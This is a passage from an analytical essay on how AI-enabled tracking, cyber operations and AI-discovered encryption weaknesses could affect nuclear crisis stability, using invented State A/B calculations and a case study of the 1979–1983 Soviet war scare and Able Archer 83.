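Lindsay's argument concerns what each side knows, while Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, starts from the structure of the network. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. One with many small nodes and many routes, like the internet, keeps working after losing a large number of them. One that depends on a few large hubs is quicker and easier to control, but it can collapse after small losses.

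She combines this with entanglement, the sharing of bases, sensors or networks by nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. The combinations lead her to expect different dangers:

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent nuclear use most likely | Accidental nuclear use most likely |
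| Kept separate | Deliberate nuclear use most likely | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Central hubs invite deliberate attack because the attacker can be fairly sure of the result. If State B sends all its orders through one command centre that handles nothing else, State A knows what it would be hitting and what State B would lose. State A might then think a first strike could succeed.

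Sharing the centre with conventional forces makes State A less certain, but it also risks inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side does not expect the other to find its action so threatening. In a conventional war, State A might attack the centre to stop State B's tanks and aircraft, and State B might mistake this for the start of a nuclear disarming strike. Adding more nodes and routes makes a single shared centre a less tempting target, but operators understand a complicated network less well, and its failures are more likely to surprise them.

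AI has made the sensors in American networks more resilient but the processing of their data more fragile. Missile warning once depended on a few satellites that rarely did conventional work. Many sensors now serve both purposes, and Schneider thinks that AI can help the system keep working when some of them fail. But the data is analysed in a few large data centres, which have become valuable targets.

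Schneider is most worried about attacks on trust in data. If operators learn that someone has altered a little of their information, they may stop trusting any of it. She thinks hubs that rely on complex algorithms are especially exposed, because their users can't easily check how the software reached its answer. During an alert, with forces ready to fire and only minutes to decide, the result could be accidental nuclear use. She also calls command centres the most dangerous vulnerability, which seems to conflict with this, but the two claims are compatible if likelihood counts as well as damage. Losing a command centre would be worse, but centres are the hardest targets, whereas she expects manipulating data to become easier.

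Schneider's argument is mainly theoretical. She applies ideas about networks to the known parts of nuclear forces and doesn't test them systematically against past crises. She also describes research that points the other way. Studies of real cyber incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys have found little sign that cyber operations lead to more violent crises. Researchers have suggested that this is because the physical effects are usually slight, or because people react to them less emotionally than to bombs. So far, people have also tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. Schneider concludes that cyber operations will probably not have the "Armageddon effects" many fear. These findings are reassuring about ordinary cyber attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would react if it discovered an intruder in its launch network during a nuclear crisis.

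### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption keeps messages secret and helps recipients check who sent them. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The officials said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

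British officials confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He said that his agency had learned of the matter through classified channels, that there was "no immediate threat", and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said it would remain "the domain of national security", which is less reassuring to a foreign general staff than to bank customers.

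On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name an algorithm either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

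None of these officials or companies said the weaknesses affect any nuclear network. Lindsay describes nuclear technology as specialised and highly controlled, so it may not share a weakness found in the encryption that protects websites. But a foreign planner now knows that American AI systems have found weaknesses in encryption people rely on, and that the American government knows the details. The planner doesn't know which methods are weak, how weak they are, or what else the models have found.

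Outsiders have filled the gap with guesses. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several from security specialists, some of whom may have had inside information, and adds that only people with access to secrets can say whether the NSA already knew. A rival would badly want to know, since an agency that had known for years could have been reading messages all that time. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) then relayed a report that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. Soghoian says the proposed rules include security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the agency. An agency might want such rules to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, or to use it first.

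The public warning is some evidence of defensive intent. A government that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep quiet, but the United States announced that they existed and told everyone how to avoid them. State B can follow the same advice, but replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Until State B has replaced any encryption it thinks might be weak, its planners have to guess how much of its traffic State A can read. American planners have a similar problem because, as the two companies noted, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

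## Working out when fear leads to an alert or an attack

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may still do nothing. State B's response depends on how likely it thinks an attack is and on what it would gain or lose by acting first. Estimating these separately helps because an AI system can change one a great deal and barely affect the other. All the figures for State A and State B below are invented to show how the reasoning works, and they don't estimate the risk between any real countries.

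### What a deployment reveals about intentions

Suppose State B's analysts put the chance that State A is planning a first strike at 2%, and State A then fields its tracking system. The analysts think a government planning a first strike would have a 95% chance of fielding such a system, because it would almost certainly want one. They put the chance at 80% for a government with no such plan, since it might also want the system to watch for missile launches or reassure its allies.

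State B can combine these figures using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Of 1,000 governments in State A's position, 20 would be planning a first strike, and 19 of those would field the system. The other 980 would have no such plan, but 784 of them would field it too. Of the 803 governments with the system, 19 would be planning a first strike, so seeing the system should raise State B's estimate that State A is planning one only slightly, from 2% to 2.4%.

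Suppose instead that State A moves the system's drones and ground stations close to State B's launch sites in the middle of a crisis. The analysts put the probability of this move at 0.90 for a government planning an attack and 0.10 for any other government. Of the 1,000 governments, 18 would-be attackers and 98 others would make the move, so the estimate rises from 2% to 15.5% (18 out of 116). The evidence is strong because a would-be attacker is nine times as likely as any other government to act this way, compared with only about 1.2 times in the first case. Neither calculation depends on the quality of the software.

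Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why the ratio is often close to one. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so a state that is content with the existing order may buy the same weapons as an aggressor. Jervis's example of forces that hunt submarines is a close parallel to the tracking system. A state that does not intend to attack its rival's missile submarines could reassure the rival by doing without such forces. But it may need anti-submarine research to learn how to protect its own submarines, and the forces themselves to defend its shipping against ordinary attack submarines. Tracking software has the same problem, since a program that finds nuclear missile launchers can probably find air-defence vehicles too.

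Actions with no innocent use reveal more. Jervis gives an example from January 1939, when Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the further weapons were for. State B could ask the same about a tracker that ignored every vehicle except its nuclear launchers. But such inferences can be wrong, because governments tend to underestimate how threatening they look and so misread why a rival is building up its forces.

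The result also depends heavily on how suspicious State B already was. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, because neither expected the other to attack. The table shows both calculations for a trusting, a wary and a deeply suspicious State B.

| State B's estimate beforehand | If State A fields the system in peacetime | If State A moves it near launch sites in a crisis |
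|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 50% |

### When striking first would pay

State B estimates that State A will attack with probability *q*. If State B attacks pre-emptively, it suffers a loss *F*, mostly from State A's retaliation. If it waits, it suffers a larger loss *S* with probability *q*, and otherwise loses nothing. Attacking first is better only if *F* is smaller than *q* × *S*, so *q* must exceed *F*/*S*.

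If State B would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by letting State A strike first, the threshold is 95%. If State B's attack could destroy much of State A's arsenal, lowering *F* to 60, the threshold would be 60%. Even the deeply suspicious State B, which reaches 50% in the middle of the crisis, stays below both thresholds.

Schelling (1980), in the later edition of his 1960 book, expresses the same test as odds, dividing the loss from wrongly attacking by the extra loss from wrongly waiting. With a first-strike loss of 95, State B loses 95 needlessly if it attacks a State A that had no hostile plan. If State B waits and State A does attack, State B loses only 5 more than it would have by pre-empting. State B would therefore need odds of 19 to 1 that the attack was coming. Pre-emption is hard to justify because a mistaken strike starts the war it was meant to avoid, and striking first reduces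 the loss only slightly even if the fear was correct.

State A's tracking system does little to change this. It makes waiting more dangerous for State B but doesn't protect State B from retaliation if it strikes first. If the system raised *S* from 100 to 110, the threshold would fall only from 95% to 86%. A preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, requires a different calculation.

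### Why an alert takes much less

State B can put its forces on alert, a milder step than attacking. It can recall crews, send launchers out of their garages and remove some of the steps that delay a launch. Suppose that the alert itself brings a loss of 1, from the expense and a slightly higher chance of an accident. If State A then attacks, the alert reduces State B's loss by 20, because more launchers survive. The alert is worthwhile if *q* exceeds 1/20, or 5%. With *q* at 2.4%, State B leaves its forces as they are.

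Now suppose that the tracking system could find most of the launchers unless they had already scattered. The alert would then reduce the loss by 50, and the threshold would fall to 1/50, or 2%. State B's estimate of 2.4% now exceeds the threshold, so it raises the alert. It does so almost entirely because the threshold fell, since its view of State A's intentions has hardly changed. Even if State A truthfully said that it had no plan to attack, and State B's generals mostly believed it, they could still send out the launchers.

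The cost of 1 also leaves out harm to State A. If an alert makes an accidental launch more likely, State A bears much of that risk, and State B has little reason to count it. Schelling compares the problem to a factory whose production harms its neighbours. A state that protects itself against surprise attack harms its rival, so both states will tend to protect themselves more than is good for the two of them together.

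### Why planners assume the worst

In the last calculation, State B's planners assumed that the tracking system worked. Suppose they actually think it has a one in ten chance of working. The alert would then save an average of 23 (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20), and the threshold would be 4.3%. A planner who used this average would not raise the alert at 2.4%, but one who assumed the worst, that the system works, would. Assuming the worst about the software is therefore enough to change State B's decision, even if its planners don't assume the worst about State A's motives.

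Planners have several reasons to think this way. Jervis argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more dangerous it is for that state to wait for clear evidence. His example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before responding. Austria had strong neighbours and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries at the first sign of trouble, which Britain rejected. A State B that relies on 60 launchers that can be found faces the same danger as Austria if it waits.

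Intentions can also change faster than forces. Jervis points out that leaders who are committed to peace can't bind their successors, so even if State B trusts State A's present government, it has to consider that the next one will inherit any tracking system this one buys.

Lack of information can also lead analysts to assume the worst. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, argues that many influences lead analysts towards worst-case assessments when they know little about a possible threat, and that they know especially little about cyber threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, makes a similar point about AI. Analysts can count ships and missiles and work out what they do, but experts dispute whether benchmarks measure an AI model properly, and nobody knows how a benchmark score would translate into performance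 in battle. The commentary adds that people have incentives to exaggerate in arms races. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in bombers and then in missiles, but neither gap existed.

Some worst-case planning is sensible. A country that assumes its rival will strike first builds better shelters, which threaten nobody. The assumption becomes dangerous when planners use it to decide what to do in a crisis. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American defence-policy research group, criticised Pentagon planners it called "uncertainty hawks" for giving attention to any danger that seemed remotely possible. A planner who applies this thinking to State A's intentions as well as its software will set *q* close to 100%, so even the 95% threshold gives no protection.

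### How one alert leads to another

Schelling begins his study of surprise attack with an example of how fear might multiply. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling found that fear of attack doesn't build on itself between two rational players. He gave peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being the victim of one −0.5. He then assumed that each player might attack irrationally or by mistake, with a probability that both players knew. If that probability is 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back. If it is 80% for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so the risk alone is enough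 to make both attack at once. The better choice switches at 50%, and on either side of that line, reasoning about the other player's fears doesn't change it.

He also found two ways to bring back the growing fear. One is nervousness, which can make a frightened householder more likely to shoot without deciding to. The burglar then has more to fear and becomes more likely to shoot too.

The other is a warning system, in which the players can be calm. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will launch on weaker evidence, so it will respond to more false alarms. This raises the risk that it will attack its rival by mistake, so the rival also becomes willing to launch on weaker evidence. Both end up in more danger than if neither had adjusted, although each adjustment was sensible by itself. Schelling notes an exception when the rival has a better warning system. Such a rival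 is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake is worse for the attacker, which can be reason enough to become more careful.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and the alert in the example can start one. State A's analysts also begin with a 2% estimate, in their case of the chance that State B is planning to attack. They then see State B's launchers leave their garages. They think the probability of this is 0.90 if State B is planning an attack and 0.30 if it is not. Of 1,000 governments in State B's position, 20 would be planning an attack, and 18 of them would raise the alert. So would 294 of the other 980. State A's estimate therefore rises to 5.8% (18 out of 312). If State A's threshold for an alert is 5%, it now raises one. The tracking system makes this step quicker because its purpose is to detect when the launchers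 move.

State B's next estimate depends on whether its analysts consider State B's own part in causing State A's alert. If they treat the alert as fresh evidence, with the same probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30, their estimate rises from 2.4% to 6.8%. If they recognise that State A is probably responding to them, they should expect an alert even from a peaceful State A. Raising the second probability from 0.30 to 0.80 means the estimate rises only to 2.7%, and the spiral almost stops.

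Governments often fail to make this correction. Jervis describes a 1949 exchange in which the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, and a senator agreed that only a country contemplating aggression had anything to fear from the treaty that created NATO. Acheson added that any country that complained should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. On this view, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. If both governments reason like Acheson, and each counts every new move by the other as fresh evidence of the same strength, four moves raise an estimate from 2% to 62%, above the lower of the two thresholds for attack. It takes seven to pass 95%.

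### How rarely pre-emption is rational

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which going first has an advantage and yet nobody ever attacks, and identified four general conditions that ensure this. His findings challenge the usual account of how such a crisis ends. In that account, even a successful first strike can't save a state from terrible retaliation, but a pre-emptive strike may still look like the least bad choice if war seems likely enough and going first has some advantage. Powell concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages alone.

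The threshold calculation above shares this fault, because it gives State B only two choices. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) models a crisis in which a state can also back down, and repeatedly chooses between quitting and holding on a little longer. Suppose State B could end the crisis by giving up the disputed territory, at a loss of 30. Waiting is then best if *q* is below 30%, and conceding is best above that. Striking first, at a loss of 95 or even 60, is never best, however frightened State B becomes.

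Stability also depends on the number of nuclear powers. In the games studied in *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a crisis among *M* nuclear superpowers is completely stable if each would strike first only when it thought the probability of war was above (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is one half for two powers and two thirds for three. With only State A and State B involved, thresholds of 95% and 60% both meet this condition. If a third power joined the crisis, the 60% threshold would be too low to guarantee stability, though the state with that threshold wouldn't necessarily attack.

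The formula can be roughly understood by adding up the chances. With two powers, each would attack only if it thought the other more likely than not to attack first. They can't both be right, because the two chances would add up to more than 100%. This isn't a proof, since it ignores simultaneous launches, but it suggests that the argument is vulnerable to misjudgment. Two governments with secret software and a habit of assuming the worst can easily both be wrong. State B will also concede only if it believes conceding will end the danger. Its leaders may see little difference between conceding and losing a war if they expect State A to depose them afterwards.

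Powell's work also leaves a second danger in place. In his account of crises, which develops Schelling's, states put pressure on each other by taking steps that increase the risk of events getting out of control. They do this reluctantly, and each has a limit, called its resolve, which is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. If everyone knows which state has more resolve, the other gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when states are unsure which has more resolve, and a secret tracking system adds to that uncertainty.

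The tracking system could also increase State A's resolve. Suppose that, compared with backing down, State A would gain 5 by winning the dispute and lose 100 in a nuclear exchange. It should accept a risk of exchange of up to about 5% (5/105). If it believes that the tracker would cut its loss to 40, it should accept a risk of up to about 11% (5/45). Powell reached a similar conclusion about American missile defences in 2003. Unless they were extremely effective, he expected them to make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because the country would press its interests harder. This would happen even if American leaders judged the defences correctly.

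*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. Powell's games give good reason to think that these incentives will usually be weak, but a chain of alerts reduces leaders' control over escalation.

### A state too weak to disarm its rival

State B has 60 launchers and a much stronger opponent, State A. If State B attacked first, most of State A's weapons would survive and State A would destroy it. Fear of the tracking system can't make such an attack sensible, because the attack wouldn't remove the threat. Khrushchev used this argument in 1962. Jervis writes that when Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that Soviet leaders were sane and understood that they could not successfully attack the United States. Kennedy therefore had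 no reason to consider a pre-emptive strike.

The argument almost rules out a disarming strike by State B, but it is much weaker for State A. Suppose that State A would lose 100 if State B fired all 60 missiles. Without the tracker, State A would still lose 90 if it struck first, so its threshold for pre-emption is 90%. With the tracker, only a few launchers would survive, so State A would lose 40 and its threshold would be 40%. The state that owns the AI system therefore has the stronger motive to pre-empt. State A's estimate of 5.8% is still far below 40%, but State B's planners know that the threshold has fallen and that their launchers are easiest to hit before they scatter. This gives them a reason to raise the alert early.

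State B might also use a few nuclear weapons without trying to disarm State A. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) describes a memo that Schelling sent to Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. NATO could not hold West Berlin by conventional means, and Schelling argued that any nuclear use should aim to increase the danger for the Soviet Union until it backed down, with the destruction of targets incidental. State B might reason the same way if it was losing a conventional war and saw State A's software finding its launchers one after another. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought Schelling's approach was a "mug's game". He reasoned that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would answer with 12, until one side decided to gain the advantages of a full first strike.

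### Politics and the causes of war

Gavin's main objection is that Schelling and his colleagues treated war as something that weapons and military plans could cause almost by themselves, an idea with little historical support. They worried about surprise attack, accidental war, inadvertent escalation and arms races, but historians have found few modern wars that began mainly for any of these reasons.

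Pearl Harbor was the model for a surprise attack, but it came after the United States had demanded that Japan leave China and give up its gains in Southeast Asia. Both governments understood that this made war very likely. Gavin compares the demand to the United States telling the Soviet Union in the late 1950s to abandon Eastern Europe, while trying to cut off resources it needed to survive. The Americans were surprised by where Japan attacked, but they had expected war. He makes a similar point about Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, which followed months of clear signs.

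The First World War was the model for an accidental war, in which mobilisation timetables supposedly forced governments into a conflict none of them wanted. Most historians now think the governments chose war through a deliberate political process. Britain and France also had an intense naval arms race in the mid-nineteenth century without coming close to war. AI Frontiers' commentary similarly argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions.

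In the example, Gavin's objection applies mainly to the starting estimate. If relations are good and State B begins at 0.1%, even a deployment near its launch sites in a crisis raises the estimate only to 0.9%, so State B doesn't raise the alert at either threshold. A government that wants to avoid a spiral may therefore achieve more by settling the dispute than by adjusting its software.

The history is less settled than this suggests. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 did resemble a world in which attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive preparations, though he admits that his theory can't easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. According to AI Frontiers' commentary, too, a mistaken belief in the advantage of attacking helped bring on the war, and there is a similar belief about AI today.

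Gavin's cases also come from before the nuclear age, when a country that suffered a surprise attack usually had months or years to recover. He accepts that missiles greatly shortened military timetables, and that it was understandable for strategists to look to 1914 for guidance. For 1914 he relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who rejects the idea of an accidental war. But Powell quotes Trachtenberg's conclusions about the Cuban missile crisis, which were that leading American officials believed a nuclear war could come without either side deciding in cold blood to start one, and that they knowingly accepted some risk of it to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Politics governed that crisis, as Gavin would expect, and leaders made deliberate use of the danger of losing control.

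## Checking the reasoning against the Soviet war scare of 1979–1983

Between 1979 and 1983, Soviet leaders increasingly took new American weapons as evidence that the United States might be planning a first strike. The fullest official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in censored form in 2015. The historian Simon Miles makes the main case against it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records as well as American ones.

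The American weapons that alarmed Moscow were built partly out of fear of Soviet missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, writes that Soviet missile programmes of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, and that the United States began a massive military build-up largely in reaction.

### What Soviet leaders feared

The build-up included two very accurate missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5. Soviet officials took their accuracy as a sign that American war plans concentrated on destroying nuclear weapons and command posts. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the high command had similarly concluded from earlier deployments of intercontinental missiles that the missile fields were first-strike weapons.

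The United States planned to base the Pershing II missile in West Germany from late 1983. New radars and satellites had just given Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' notice of an attack by American land-based missiles, and a little over 15 minutes' notice of a submarine attack on Moscow. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II would cut this to about eight minutes. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500 kilometres and a warhead that could penetrate the earth.

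Eight minutes mattered because so few people could order retaliation. The Board estimated that at most three political leaders had this authority, and that the General Secretary might have to decide alone if time was very short. Only the leadership could release the codes that unlocked the missiles, so killing the leaders could have left the whole arsenal useless. The leaders were also in poor health. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985.

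In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against missiles. Soviet officials feared that the accurate missiles would destroy most of their forces and the defence would stop the rest, the same combination as in the 60-launcher example.

Soviet planners had some reason to doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. They had more than 7,000 strategic weapons in the late 1970s but kept no bombers on runway alert and only about 15 to 18% of their missile submarines at sea. Long and Green, who studied American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles, conclude that these efforts had important successes and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts accepted. The Soviet leadership knew part of this at the time because the Walker-Whitworth spy ring had revealed how well the Americans tracked Soviet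 submarines.

Later American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 its planners required for their military objectives. Even 1,500 warheads could have threatened more damage than any American president would accept. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff and one of the most alarmed Soviet officials, similarly wrote in September 1983 that the defending side would always have enough weapons left to do unacceptable damage.

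### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made collecting signs of such an attack its top intelligence priority. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which added the word for "surprise".

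Moscow assumed that a government can't prepare for nuclear war without leaving traces. It asked its officers to watch the American president's airborne headquarters, civil defence agencies and NATO's consultations on nuclear weapons. It also wanted reports on blood drives, slaughterhouses, and movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Miles also lists museums that closed to evacuate their collections and unusually full car parks at government buildings. The KGB thought that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, enough time for such signs to appear.

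Most of these signs also appear in peacetime. The final list, which the KGB and its allies settled only in 1986, had 292 signs. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, officers would see about 15 of them in that time.

In February 1983 Moscow also told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They kept sending reports anyway. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a matter "of strategic importance". It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting.

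The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. Bayes' rule shows why it mattered that officers were required to report. Suppose an officer who is free to stay silent sends an alarming report with probability 0.90 if an attack is coming and 0.10 if it isn't. Two such reports, from officers working independently, would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 2% to 62%. If officers have to send whatever they find, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, and two reports should raise the estimate only to 2.2%. Moscow was receiving compulsory reports, often without clear sourcing, and was liable to read them as if officers had chosen to send them.

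The United States may also have contributed to the process. The FBI noted that American agencies had sometimes given their double agents material on military programmes that a reader could take as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

### The KGB's computer model

RYAN was also the name of a computer model. The Board says the KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model. The model had 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret data on the budget, labour and currency reserves.

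The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also relays a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked within a few weeks. It calls this attack pre-emptive, though an attack prompted by declining strength would be preventive. The Board found no evidence that the model was linked to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

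The model's designers assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they measured only strength. In the terms of the earlier calculations, the model had no separate estimate of whether the other government wanted a war, so a stronger American economy could lower the Soviet score even if American leaders had become more peaceful. The Board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

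Miles doubts that RYAN had this much influence. He describes it as a research project on using computers in intelligence, run from a KGB research institute. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German officials that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought the whole effort was a waste of time. The two accounts conflict less if the KGB had a working model of relative strength but was still trying to build a system that could detect an attack from the list of signs. Even so, a monthly score is much weaker evidence than a warning that would justify launching missiles.

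### Able Archer 83

Able Archer, NATO's annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, ran from 7 to 11 November in 1983. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes. New features that year included new communications procedures and a simulated progression through the stages of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

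The Warsaw Pact response was unusually large. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and some forces stayed at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock.

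The spiral of alerts described earlier could have continued, but American forces didn't respond. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw some of the Soviet activity and advised against a matching alert. The Board thought his advice was right but based more on instinct than on guidance, because nobody had told commanders what such activity might mean. The United States therefore avoided the next step partly through good judgement and partly because American intelligence didn't learn the full extent of the Soviet air alert until two weeks after the exercise.

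### Did Moscow expect an attack?

American intelligence at first doubted that Soviet leaders feared an attack. A CIA analysis from December 1983, released by the National Security Archive, a research institute, judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. A formal estimate in May 1984 reached the same conclusion. Soviet leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since frightened Europeans might refuse the new American missiles. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, also found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was.

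In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different assessment. Casey pointed out that many Soviet measures were costly, which is unusual for propaganda. The Soviet Union had stopped lending soldiers and lorries for the harvest and had switched tractor factories to making tanks. Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us", according to the National Security Archive (2013).

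The Board later sided with this view, concluding that Soviet leaders had been genuinely worried and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on a hair trigger. It found the depth of their worry over Able Archer hard to gauge. The National Security Archive calls the report the strongest evidence to date that the danger was real. But the Board drew on interviews with American and British officials and good access to Western files, and these could not establish what the Politburo believed.

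Miles finds that much of the later literature on Able Archer depends on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow during the exercise, but nobody has found it in the archives. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, whereas in September it had met at once after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

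The timing of the alert is also evidence that Soviet commanders did not greatly fear the exercise. Miles says that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear weapons, whereas the Board says only that it had evidently ended by 11 November. If Miles is right, the commanders ended the alert just when the exercise would have given the best cover for an attack. They had also been calm during the false missile warning of 26 September, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgement.

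Miles relies heavily on former Soviet officials, whose memories may be self-serving, and most KGB files remain closed. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that the General Staff had not considered war imminent, but the Board quotes him as saying in 1984 that it was. Still, there is strong evidence that the Soviets did not decide to pre-empt in November 1983. The Board is more convincing about the longer period, because feigned fear can't easily explain years of expensive preparations.

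Andropov may have described the underlying worry best in July 1981, when he told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. This fits the earlier finding that a country needs much less fear to go on alert than to attack. Between 1980 and the mid-1980s, for example, the Soviet navy cut the notice that submarines on duty needed from four hours to 20 minutes.

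### Perimeter

Shorter launch times did not solve the problem of decapitation, an attack that destroys the leadership before it can order retaliation. Geist and Lohn describe Perimeter, a late Cold War system, as the Soviet answer to this fear. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, known as the "Dead Hand", that would have fired the surviving missiles if it could not contact the political leadership after a first strike. The Soviet Union seems to have chosen a version that would pass launch authority to commanders in the field, so a person would still have to act.

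Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who trust that someone will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire during the eight minutes in which a warning might still prove false. But it could also have given officers authority to launch if it wrongly classified a communications failure as an attack. Russian media accounts say that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, though current Russian views of AI are a separate matter.

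### A capability that cannot be photographed

Most of the weapons that frightened Soviet leaders were visible. The Soviets could count Pershing launchers and still overestimated the missile's range by 700 kilometres, so State B could learn even less from a photograph of State A's data centre. But the Soviets could act even on a mistaken range, and in 1985 they moved a reserve missile command post from Smolensk to Orenburg, out of the Pershing II's reach. State B can't move its launchers out of range of a tracking program in the same way, because its reach depends on sensors that may be overhead and on software that can improve overnight.

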